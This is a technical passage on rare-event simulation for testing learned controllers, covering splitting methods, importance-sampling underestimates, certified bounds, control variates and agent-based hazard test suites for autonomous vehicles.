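Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions, and the exact number of stages beyond that hardly matters. In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) likewise found that any stage probability between 0.1 and 0.3 is about as efficient as the best one. As the failure probability p falls, the computation needed for splitting grows with the square of the number of stages, and therefore with (log p)², while the computation needed for crude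 Monte Carlo grows as 1/p.

### What correlation costs

The 23% assumes independent samples, which subset simulation provides only in its first stage. Later samples resemble their neighbours in the chain, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand fresh draws. The squared error of a later stage becomes

(1 − p_k)/(p_k n) × (1 + γ), with γ = 2 Σ (1 − j/10) ρ_j for j from 1 to 9,

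where ρ_j is the correlation between two scenarios j steps apart in a chain of ten, each scored 1 if it reaches the next threshold and 0 if not. If the correlation halves with each step, γ is 1.6. The six squared errors then add up to 0.009 × (1 + 5 × 2.6) = 0.126, and the relative error rises from 23% to 35%. Bringing it back to 23% would take 14,000 runs. If the correlation shrinks by only a fifth at each step, the error is 50%.

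Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the chains as independent although many share an ancestor. In the worst case, the chains reject every change. Each of the 100 survivors of the first stage then becomes ten identical copies, so only ten different scenarios survive the second stage and one survives the third.

The correlation between a chain's samples depends largely on the size of the proposed changes. Very small changes produce near-duplicates, while large ones usually lead out of the dangerous region, so the chain rejects them and repeats the current scenario. Zuev suggests adjusting the size until the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of the altered scenarios. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes generating each stage's samples by importance sampling instead of Markov chains, but this again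 requires a proposal distribution.

### Copying a run in progress

In subset simulation, every altered scenario runs from the beginning. If the simulator can save its complete state, the tester can instead split a run partway through. For the cut-in, the tester starts 1,000 runs and saves each one when its time to collision first falls to 2.5 seconds. If 100 runs get that far, the first factor is 0.1. The tester copies each saved state ten times and continues the copies with fresh randomness, so the other driver may brake in one copy and accelerate in another. The fraction of copies that reach 2 seconds is the second factor, and the tester repeats the process at lower thresholds down to zero.

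This variant belongs to a family called sequential Monte Carlo. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, apply it to breakdowns in wireless networks. They say the tester must be able to pause a simulator run, resume it from the saved state, and supply new random inputs each time it resumes. With a learned controller, the saved state has to include the controller's own memory, such as its record of recent camera images. Chance must also affect the later part of the run. If it affects only the starting conditions, all ten copies will do the same thing, and subset simulation is the better choice.

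*Free flight collision risk estimation by sequential Monte Carlo simulation* (Blom, Krystul and colleagues, 2006) applies this approach to collision risk in a proposed form of air traffic in which aircraft keep themselves apart without instructions from the ground. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Blom, Bakker and Krystul, 2007) sets out the mathematical theory behind the approach, which Pierre Del Moral and co-workers developed earlier.

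*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies splitting to road traffic. In the simulation, two automated cars travel at 20 metres per second in the outer lanes of a three-lane motorway, and both decide to move into the same gap in the middle lane. One car never notices the other. The second car notices the first once they are close enough, takes about 0.6 seconds to react, and returns to its lane if it predicts a collision within 10 seconds.

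As their measure of danger, the researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car, the largest twice the size of the smallest. A run reaches a new stage when the corresponding ellipses of the two cars first overlap, and an overlap of the smallest pair, which fit tightly around the cars, counts as a collision. They ran 100 trials with 100 copies per stage and averaged the results for several settings of the distance at which the second car becomes aware of the first:

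| Awareness distance (relative to the smallest ellipse) | Splitting | Crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 191 per million | 180 per million |
| 1.6275 | 86 per million | 79 per million |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 per million | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 per million | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 per million | 0 |

The two methods give similar estimates where both found collisions. Increasing the awareness distance by 10% reduces the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. Splitting produced the lowest estimate with at most 60,000 partial runs. If its six stages were equally difficult and the copies were independent, the average of the 100 trials would have a relative error of about 9%.

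Zaker and colleagues do not report the actual error or the number of crude runs. A crude estimate of exactly 79 per million suggests about a million runs. At a true rate of 7.6 per million, a million runs should contain seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 2,000. Either the zeros come from fewer runs or the splitting estimate of 7.6 per million is too high.

### Neural bridge sampling

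Ordinary splitting uses hard thresholds: a scenario either passes or it doesn't, and a chain has no indication of which changes would bring it nearer to failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty on safe scenarios. At stage k they sample from a distribution proportional to

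ρ_k(x) = p₀(x) exp(−β_k max(f(x) − g, 0)).

Failures keep their full base density, while safe scenarios lose more of theirs the further they are from failing. At the first stage, β₀ = 0 and the distribution is the base distribution. As β_k increases from stage to stage, the distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to failures, which is the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

Because the penalty is gradual, it has a slope, and the chains can follow the slope towards danger. The researchers also train a normalizing flow at each stage to reshape the space of scenarios so that the chains can move through it more easily. The stages are no longer nested sets, so they cannot estimate a factor by counting survivors. Each factor is instead the ratio of the total areas under ρ_k and ρ_{k−1}, which they calculate from samples of both:

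Z_k/Z_{k−1} = E_{k−1}[√(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1})] / E_k[√(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k)].

The product of these ratios, multiplied by the share of failures in the last sample, is the estimate of p.

They gave each method the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000 depending on the system, and counted the search as part of the cost, which most of the importance-sampling studies did not. The typical relative errors over ten trials (the square roots of the mean squared errors that the paper reports) were:

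| System | Failures per million | Crude Monte Carlo | Ordinary splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, stronger thrusters | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, weaker thrusters | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing controller A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
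| Racing controller B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the rocket landings, even though each involved 100 random numbers describing wind gusts. It did worse than crude Monte Carlo on the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupy a thin, irregular region that the chains could hardly move through. Other researchers had proved that this car's neural network always reaches a required score when the car starts at rest within a certain range. Sinha and colleagues added a slight random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the car sometimes failed.

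The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one was more than twice as likely to get a disastrously low score. Crude Monte Carlo could not distinguish their failure rates with the runs allowed. The reference values are uncertain, since they come from 2 million crude runs that would have contained only about 50 and 19 failures.

Neural bridge sampling needs the slope of the safety measure, which many simulators do not provide. For the racing game, the researchers fitted a statistical model to recent runs and used its slope.

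### Choosing a measure of danger

Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't require the tester to fit a proposal distribution, and it has no weights that could distort the estimate. But it needs more samples on easy problems. In the earlier example of a normal variable exceeding 5, splitting would take about 40,000 independent samples for a 10% relative error, while the cross-entropy method took about 4,600 runs, including its search. Splitting is more useful when failures are too complicated for the tester to describe with a proposal.

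Splitting depends on the intermediate measure of danger, which decides which runs survive. López and Azarbahram say the measure should rise on average as failure approaches and give warning while the outcome is still open. The ideal measure would be the probability of eventual failure from the current state. Testers don't know that probability in advance, so they use a substitute, and a natural choice such as time to collision can be poor. Time to collision is infinite for a car that follows five metres behind another at the same speed, because the gap is not closing. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the controller does not react, they touch after 1.1 seconds. A tester who splits on time to collision would discard the close-following run as safe and copy one in which a car approaches a distant queue at speed. The ellipses that Zaker and colleagues used depend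 on distance, so they would register the short gap.

### Failure without warning

No choice of thresholds helps if the measure stays normal until the failure happens. Suppose the controller has a gradual kind of failure with a probability of one in a million, and a sudden kind, ten times as common, in which a rare pattern of light makes it swerve into the next lane. Scenarios that differ slightly from the sudden failures are completely safe. A first batch of 1,000 scenarios has a 99% chance of containing no sudden failure. The survivors then all lead toward the gradual failure, their chains produce only more scenarios of that kind, and the estimate comes out near one in a million when the true probability is eleven in a million.

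In the other 1% of cases, the first batch contains a sudden failure. That failure survives, and its chain multiplies it tenfold at each stage. After two stages it makes up a tenth of the sample, so the algorithm stops with an estimate of about one in 1,000. The average over many repetitions is roughly correct, but almost every individual estimate is about eleven times too low.

Copying runs in progress has a similar problem. If three stages bring the time to collision down to 1 second and the final jump to a crash has a probability of one in 1,000, then 1,000 copies will produce one crash on average. But 37% of the time they will produce none, which makes the whole product zero. López and Azarbahram call this particle extinction. Adding thresholds can prevent it if the measure passes through intermediate values on the way to the crash, but not if it jumps.

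### When the simulator cannot be copied

Many driving simulators combine a graphics engine, a physics engine and the controller's own software, and cannot save all three at the same instant. Subset simulation still works if the tester can rerun a scenario with chosen random inputs. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) treats the entire history of random inputs as one long list of numbers and measures danger by the most extreme response during the run. The chains alter the list and run each new version from the start. This takes more computation per sample. A small change to an early input can also alter everything that follows, and if the new run is no longer dangerous, the chain rejects it.

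The tester must also control all the randomness that affects the outcome. If the same inputs give a near miss on one run and a safe pass on the next, perhaps because the software's timing varies, a run may survive a stage because of chance effects that the runs copied from it do not reproduce.

López and Azarbahram suggest replacing such a simulator with a generative model trained on recorded runs, which can continue from any intermediate state. Splitting then estimates the failure rate in the generative model, which can differ from the original system's if the recorded runs contain few examples of how failures develop.

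## How can an estimate come out far too low, and what guards against it?

Importance sampling and splitting can both miss an entire kind of failure and still report a narrow margin of error. The estimate is then accurate only for the probability of the failures that the method found.

### A second failure region

In the earlier normal example, the controller fails when X exceeds 5. Suppose it also fails when X falls below −4.5. If X measures how aggressively another driver cuts in, the new failures might involve drivers who hesitate so long that the controller misjudges them. X falls below −4.5 with probability 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ and exceeds 5 with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so the failure probability p is now 3.68 × 10⁻⁶, and 92% of it comes from the region below −4.5.

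A tester who doesn't know this makes 570 draws from the proposal centred at 5. About 285 of them fail, as before, and the estimate comes out near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. The true p is 13 times the estimate and 11 times the interval's upper limit.

The estimator is still unbiased because the proposal can produce values below −4.5, but it does so only about once in 10²¹ draws. The importance weight at −4.5 is e³⁵, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵, so a single such draw in a sample of 570 would push the estimated probability to nearly 3 trillion. The average over all possible samples is correct only because it includes these huge estimates, which no tester will ever see. By the variance formula, reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 4 × 10²³ draws.

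*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version, in which failures lie above γ or below −kγ. The example has γ = 5 and k = 0.9. As γ grows, the true squared relative error of one draw grows exponentially, but the value calculated from a sample of practical size grows only in proportion to γ. The estimate settles at the probability of the upper region alone.

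The size of the shortfall depends on what the proposal misses. In a test with four equally probable regions, *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) finds that a proposal aimed at only one of them gives a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a milder case in which the estimate is almost always about 46% too low, and lists detecting such errors as future work.

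### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

Testers often use the sample variance to decide whether they have made enough runs. But a region that no run reached adds nothing to the sample variance. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, with high probability, this check will be passed within a number of runs that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the proposal fits the problem. A small sample variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient.

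Another common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives as

ESS = 1/Σ w̄ᵢ²,

where the w̄ᵢ are the weights rescaled to add up to 1. It equals the number of runs when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single run carries all the weight. For the 285 failures in the example, it is about 85, which looks adequate. For all 570 draws it is only about 3, but this is no warning of a missing region. It would be just as low if the second region did not exist and the estimate were accurate, because a good proposal for rare failures deliberately avoids ordinary scenarios.

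*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) proposes a statistic, k̂, that measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. A k̂ above 0.7 indicates an unreliable estimate, and a k̂ below 1/3 indicates a very stable one. None of the 285 failures can have a weight above 3.7 millionths, so their k̂ would be below zero. The k̂ for all 570 draws would be well above 0.7, again whether or not the second region exists.

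Unless a draw lands below −4.5, the controller with one failure region and the controller with two produce the same runs, outcomes and weights, so no statistic calculated from the sample can distinguish them.

### How splitting loses a region

Splitting misses failures that come without warning, such as a sudden swerve, and it can also lose a failure region where the warning comes later than elsewhere. Suppose the safety measure in the example is the smaller of 5 − X and 4(X + 4.5). It reaches zero at both boundaries, but on the lower side it stays high until X is close to −4.5.

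In a first batch of 1,000 scenarios, nearly all of the 100 most dangerous have X above 1.28. A scenario with a negative X is among them only if X is below −3.57, and 84% of batches contain no such scenario. The chains then change X in small steps and cannot cross the safe values in the middle, so the final estimate is again near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports errors of this kind in a two-variable problem with two failure regions and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A proposal of two normal distributions gave accurate estimates, but in a real test nobody would know that two was the right number.

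Adding components does not always fix the underestimate. In a second problem, the controller failed anywhere outside a sphere in five dimensions, so failures lay in every direction. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all gave estimates that were too low, and with more than 20,000 samples their reported errors were all small.

### Mixing in the base distribution

If a defensive mixture draws 10% of its runs from the base distribution, no weight exceeds 10. A failure below −4.5 then adds 10/N to the estimate instead of an extremely large amount.

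The mixture limits the error but is unlikely to sample the missing region. Of 10,000 runs, 1,000 come from the base distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.5 is about 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of such sets of 10,000 runs, the estimate is still 13 times too low. If one run falls in the region, it adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is then about 270 times too high. The tester would need 250 million runs for a relative error of 10%, nine times as many as with crude Monte Carlo.

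The mixture is more useful for obtaining a valid upper bound, because the tester knows the largest possible weight before making any runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives such a bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can fall below its expected value, given the variance in the sample. The derivation divides each weighted outcome by the largest possible weight, W, so that it lies between 0 and 1, applies the inequality, and multiplies by W again. With confidence 1 − β,

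p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds for any finite N and any shape of failure region, as long as the runs are independent and the tester fixes the proposal before making them.

In exchange for this generality, the last term makes the bound loose. With W = 10, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the term is 0.0086. The bound in the example is therefore correct even if no run found the lower region, but it is more than 2,000 times the true p. Reducing the last term to one in a million takes 86 million runs, however good the proposal is. By the rule of three, 3 million crude runs without a failure would be enough to bound p at one in a million. At 95% confidence, the importance-sampling bound is never lower than the bound from the same number of crude runs without a failure.

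Importance sampling helps a tester who expects failures and wants an upper bound close to the true failure rate, p. Crude Monte Carlo needs roughly 270/p runs to put the bound only 10% above p. The weighted bound needs about 100/p runs if the proposal distribution is near-perfect and 85% of the runs come from the base distribution.

The published tests of this second use covered a simulated quadrotor, which had to stay within a range of heights, and a cruise-control system. For the quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling and a reference value of 0.0137. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the runs from the base distribution kept the bound valid. In the cruise-control test, the failure rate was 0.00845. Both rates are close to one in a hundred, so neither test shows how the bound performs on rare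 failures.

### Searching again from different starts

If one search finds only one region, several searches from different starting points may find more. The tester can then combine the resulting proposals into a mixture, an approach that *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) calls multiple importance sampling. In the example, half of the draws could come from a normal distribution centred at 5 and half from one centred at −4.5:

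| Source of the runs | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Proposal centred at 5 | 4 × 10²³ |
| 90% from that proposal, 10% from the base distribution | 250 million |
| Base distribution only (crude Monte Carlo) | 27 million |
| Half centred at 5, half centred at −4.5 | 940 |

In the test with four regions, a proposal that covered all of them likewise stayed within 2% of the true value.

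It is hard to know when to stop searching. If each search has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a particular region, ten searches will all miss it 35% of the time, and 30 searches will all miss it 4% of the time. But the tester doesn't know whether that chance is one in ten or one in ten million. It depends on how the search moves through the space of scenarios, not on how often the region's failures occur in use, so the region that contributes most to p may be the hardest to find.

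Agreement between searches is weak evidence for the same reason. Testers who use Markov chains often calculate R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. They take a value near 1 as a sign that the chains have explored the whole distribution. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that an inaccurate simulation has a real chance of passing this check. The result concerns chains that propose each new state without reference to the current one. The chains in subset simulation instead make small changes to the current state, but they can also agree on a wrong estimate if they are all confined to the same region.

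### Learning an outer boundary

Arief, Henry Lam, Ding Zhao and co-workers devised Deep-PrAE, a method designed to give an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. It learns a set of scenarios large enough to contain every failure and then estimates the probability of that set. If the set also contains some safe scenarios, the estimate is too high, which is safer than too low.

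The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the controller fails in one scenario, it also fails in any scenario at least as extreme in every respect. Suppose only the other car's braking and the wetness of the road vary. If the controller avoids a crash with braking at 6 and wetness at 3, it must also avoid one whenever braking is at most 6 and wetness is at most 3. Each safe run therefore shows that a rectangle of milder scenarios is safe. All failures must lie outside these rectangles, though some scenarios there may be safe too.

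Deep-PrAE turns this into an estimate in four steps:

1. Run an ordinary rare-event search and label each scenario as safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then adjust its threshold until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely inside the rectangles.
3. Find the dominating points of the remaining region. These are the most probable scenarios in its separate parts, and together they have to account for the whole region.
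4. Centre one component of a mixture on each dominating point, sample from the mixture, and estimate the probability of the region.

The network saves effort. The rectangles alone have a jagged boundary with a dominating point at almost every corner. In the two-variable problem, that boundary had 64 dominating points, while the network's smoother boundary had two. The last step needs no simulations, because the trained network classifies each sampled scenario as inside or outside the region.

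If the assumption holds, the base distribution has a suitable known form such as a normal distribution, and the search finds every dominating point, the method has a certificate. For a chosen tolerance ε and error probability δ, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ. The number of samples needed grows only as a power of log(1/p). The theorem gives this growth rate, but not the number of samples needed for a particular controller.

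In the two-variable problem, the upper bounds were valid even though the method started with samples from the cross-entropy search, which had missed a region. For a ten-step random walk, the bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. The driving test simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. The lead car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gave 15 random inputs. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ took 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo.

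That comparison depends on monotonicity, which the researchers checked by plotting five of the 15 inputs in pairs while holding the others fixed. They had no independent value for the crash rate, because crude sampling produced no crashes. The following car kept its distance using a short formula rather than a learned controller, and with such a formula, harder braking by the car ahead can plausibly only increase the danger. A camera-based controller may fail when the sun is at one particular angle and recover when it is lower. The method would then use a safe run at the lower angle to count the failures at the higher angle as safe, and the upper bound could be too low without any warning. Arief and colleagues claim no guarantee for controllers that break the assumption, and suggest training a transformation of the inputs that restores it.

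Arief, Cen and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, tried both this method and a relative of it, Deep IS, on a learned system with many inputs. The system was a traffic-sign classifier that took images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers added random noise to each of the 1,024 pixels. Deep IS leaves out the adjustment in step 2 and runs the real classifier on the final samples. It therefore aims at p itself and gives up the guaranteed upper bound. The results for the lower noise level were:

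| Method | Estimated misclassification rate | Samples reported for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | About 2.0 per million | 18.2 million |
| Deep IS | 2.04 per million | 419,000 |
| Deep-PrAE (upper bound) | 28.8 per million | 118,000 |

The close agreement in the first two rows is partly luck. At a failure rate of 2 per million, 18.2 million crude samples contain about 36 failures, which gives a relative error of 17% rather than 10%. The 72-hour search for dominating points supplied the 100 that the researchers used, but far more existed. Omitting the others breaks a condition of the certificate, so even the upper bound was unproven in this test. The researchers could see that the answers were reasonable only because the failure rate was high enough to measure with crude Monte Carlo.

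### Learned control variates

A learned model can also reduce the error without changing which scenarios the tester simulates. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, train a classifier to predict failures from information that is available before the simulation runs. The tester draws scenarios from the base distribution as in crude Monte Carlo, and corrects the share of failures, Ȳ, as follows:

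p̂ = Ȳ − b(C̄ − c).

C̄ is the share of simulated scenarios in which the classifier predicted a failure, and c is the corresponding share for the whole base distribution. The tester can measure c accurately by running only the classifier on a very large number of scenarios. If the simulated sample happens to contain too many dangerous scenarios, C̄ exceeds c and the formula lowers the estimate.

Since C̄ equals c on average, the correction is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the classifier is, provided that the tester trained it on separate runs and fixed the coefficient b in advance. For rare failures, with the best b, the variance as a fraction of the crude variance approaches

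1 − recall × precision.

Recall is the share of failures that the classifier predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are correct. In the two-region example, a classifier that predicts only the failures above 5 has perfect precision but a recall of 8%. Using it removes 8% of the variance and leaves the estimate centred on the true p, whereas a proposal distribution aimed only at those failures made the estimate 13 times too low.

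The drawback is that the method reduces the number of runs only modestly. In a simulated power grid with an outage probability of one in a million, the best classifier cut the runs needed for a 10% margin of error at 95% confidence from 380 million to 150 million. It needed about 10,000 training runs chosen to include many extreme days. When Iyanda and Arief trained it on ordinary days instead, it was useless for outages rarer than one in 10,000. The confidence intervals were also too narrow when a sample contained only about two outages, and became reliable at about twenty. The method has not yet been tested on a learned controller.

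### Guarantees for a learned controller

A learned controller may have hundreds of inputs and may fail in places nobody has thought to look. Deep-PrAE's certificate does not hold for such a controller, because nobody can establish the monotonicity it requires. Repeated searches offer no guarantee even for simpler systems. The empirical Bernstein bound and the control variate still apply, but neither needs much less simulation than crude Monte Carlo to support a first claim that p is below one in a million.

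This can happen with any proposal fixed in advance, not just with those two methods. Suppose we divide all scenarios into a million groups, each with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. However a proposal spreads its runs, at least one group receives no more than a millionth of them on average. If the controller fails only in that group, 3 million runs have about a 5% chance of missing every failure. Without some assumption about where failures lie, no such proposal is guaranteed to do better than the rule of three. Importance sampling and splitting get their large gains from such assumptions, usually that near misses lead to failures or that the search has found every important region.

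A tester can rely less on these assumptions by splitting failures by importance weight. The proposal generates failures with a weight of at most 1 at least as often as the base distribution does, so importance sampling is no more likely than crude Monte Carlo to miss them in the same number of runs. For failures with larger weights, the tester uses a separate crude sample. If M crude runs contain none of them, their total probability is below 3/M with 95% confidence. In the two-region example, a million crude runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure below −4.5.

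Crude sampling is feasible for many driving scenarios, since one processor running at 30 times real time can simulate 3 million ten-second cut-ins in about 12 days. At the aviation threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a large enough sample would take more than 11,000 processor-years at the same speed, even if no failures occurred, so any claim at that level must rely on an assumption about how the controller fails.

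## How is a hazard test suite built from simulated agents?

A hazard test suite is a set of simulated situations in which a learned controller might cause harm, with rules for judging whether the controller behaved safely in each. If the controller drives a car, the other road users can follow a fixed script or be test agents, which observe the car during the run and react to it.

Suppose a script makes a car pull into the motorway lane 12 seconds after the start, when the tested car is 18 metres behind. The developer then retrains the controller, which now drives at 28 metres per second instead of 30. After 12 seconds the tested car is 24 metres further back, so the gap is 42 metres and the test is no longer dangerous. An agent that pulls in when the gap shrinks to 18 metres would create the hazard for both versions.

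Replaying recorded traffic has the same weakness because the recorded road users cannot respond when the tested car changes its behaviour, as Waymo points out in *Sim Agents*. If the new controller brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind may hit the tested car, and the simulator will register a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

Agents can also reveal hazards that arise from interaction. For example, a car may slow for a pedestrian, who hesitates, and then both set off at the same moment. A scripted test includes this sequence only if the tester thought of it. In systems made of many autonomous parts, it is also hard to know in advance which features matter for safety. To address this, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, used machine learning to extract possible causes of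 accidents from simulations of a military system.

### From a hazard to a test

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, worked through a small example, in which pedestrians step in front of a car travelling at 9 metres per second (about 20 miles per hour) on a straight road. A tester could build a suite around this hazard as follows:

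1. List the hazards, using accident records, safety analyses and the operational design domain (the conditions in which the controller is meant to work). Here the hazard is a person in the car's path.
2. Write each hazard as a precondition, which says when a test counts, and an assertion, which says what the controller must then do. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a pedestrian who appears closer than that. Chance and colleagues therefore defined the precondition as a pedestrian entering the car's path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The assertion is that the car avoids a collision by braking or steering.
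3. Give the agents perception and goals. A pedestrian might know where the car is, walk along the pavement, and aim to cross when the car is near.
4. Run the simulation from many random starting positions, log the movements of the car and the agents, and check the assertion against the log. Saving the random seed makes it possible to repeat a failure.
5. Group the violations. A hundred collisions may have one cause, such as late detection of people emerging from behind parked vans. Useful clues are the positions of the road users before the collision, what the controller had detected, and when it braked.
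6. Measure coverage, meaning the range of situations that the runs included, and add tests for those that are missing.

The precondition prevents the common mistake of counting a run as a pass when the controller was never tested. If no pedestrian enters the zone, the car cannot break the assertion, so the run provides no evidence of the car's ability to avoid people. Counting such runs as passes makes the controller look safer than it is.

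### Do agents with goals produce better tests?

Chance and colleagues compared four kinds of pedestrian in 1,000 tests each. Random pedestrians stood still or moved in any direction at each step. Constrained random pedestrians walked along the pavement and crossed at a random time. Proximity pedestrians crossed when the car came within 22.5 metres. Election pedestrians used the same range, but only the one nearest the car crossed.

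With one pedestrian, the two kinds that reacted to the car produced more than twice as many effective tests as the random kind. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, repeated the comparison in a similar simulation and added two more capable agents. One learned when to cross by trial and error (Q-learning). The other repeatedly planned a path that kept it close to the car while limiting its time in the road and its changes of direction (model predictive control). The share of tests that met the precondition was:

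| Pedestrian behaviour | Chance and colleagues, 3 pedestrians | Franco-Vivo, 1 pedestrian | Franco-Vivo, 5 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Proximity | 85.5% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Election | 71.7% | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Q-learning | Not tested | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Model predictive control | Not tested | 14.1% | 37.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from a very simple reaction to the car's proximity. The proximity pedestrian took 86 lines of code, four more than the constrained random one. The election version took 235 lines and did worse with three pedestrians because only one of them could try. The more capable agents helped when there was a single pedestrian, but with five, their results differ from the proximity agent's by less than sampling error. Each of Franco-Vivo's figures comes from 500 tests and has a standard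 error of about two percentage points. In the earlier study, the advantage of reacting to the car also shrank as pedestrians were added, because someone in a crowd of random pedestrians is likely to end up in the car's path.

Neither study shows that agents with goals find more faults. Chance and colleagues simulated a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed and never braked, and they counted a test as effective if it met the precondition. Franco-Vivo also ignored whether the car passed the test. The agents created more opportunities for a controller to fail, but a real controller might handle all of them.

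Franco-Vivo's random pedestrians produced a very wide variety of situations and actions but the fewest useful tests. The variety is partly due to how it was measured. Each test ended as soon as a pedestrian met the precondition, so the more successful agents had less time to generate new situations. Even so, a suite can score well on variety and still rarely challenge the controller.

### Measuring coverage

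Software testers often measure coverage as the share of a program's code that their tests run. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argue that this is not enough for a robot. If the programmers wrote code for dry, wet and icy roads but forgot snow, tests can run every line without including snow. They propose measuring the range of external situations the tests include instead.

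In one example, a junction can have roads in any of the four compass directions, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes. The other road user can be a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations, each with its own box. The tester ticks a box when the controller has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule involving that road user at that junction. It is easier to tick a box before the run, for instance because the map contains both a crossroads and a lorry, but the lorry may never reach the crossroads. Agents with goals can help to bring it there.

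A test suite can tick all 60 boxes and still miss the dangerous case. Suppose the controller misjudges how long a turning lorry takes to clear a crossroads, but the error matters only when the lorry comes from the north, the car comes from the east, and the timing is unlucky. A test with a lorry going straight ahead would tick the same box. Recording where both vehicles enter and leave would divide that box into as many as 144, but would still leave out speed and timing.

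Every coverage measure relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the system fails in the same way throughout a box. This assumption is hard to defend for a learned controller, which may fail in only a small part of a box. They recommend situation coverage as one check among several, and suggest evaluating it by planting faults in the software and counting how many the tests find.

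Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, applied situation coverage to a simple simulated car and found only a very slight advantage over random tests. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, found no advantage for the systematic method at a simulated road intersection with varied environmental conditions.

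One possible reason is that random tests quickly fill boxes that are equally likely. If there are 60 such boxes, filling them all takes about 280 random tests on average, so an automated suite of several thousand tests gains little from targeting empty boxes. Targeting becomes worthwhile when some boxes are rare, because a box that comes up once in 10,000 random tests takes 10,000 tests on average to fill. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more valuable for complex and mature software, but their experiment did not test this.

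Later York projects use coverage to direct the tests as well as to assess them. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) uses the counts from earlier tests to decide which intersection situations to generate next in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) extends the approach to a drone flying in a mine and monitors its behaviour for safety violations during each run.

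### Traffic agents learned from recordings

Hand-written agents create specific hazards, but they don't behave much like ordinary traffic. To simulate ordinary traffic, developers train agents on recorded driving, as O'Kelly and colleagues did for their motorway simulation. Many recent models work like language models. SMART, for example, divides driving into half-second movements and predicts each road user's next movement from the map and everyone's recent motion.

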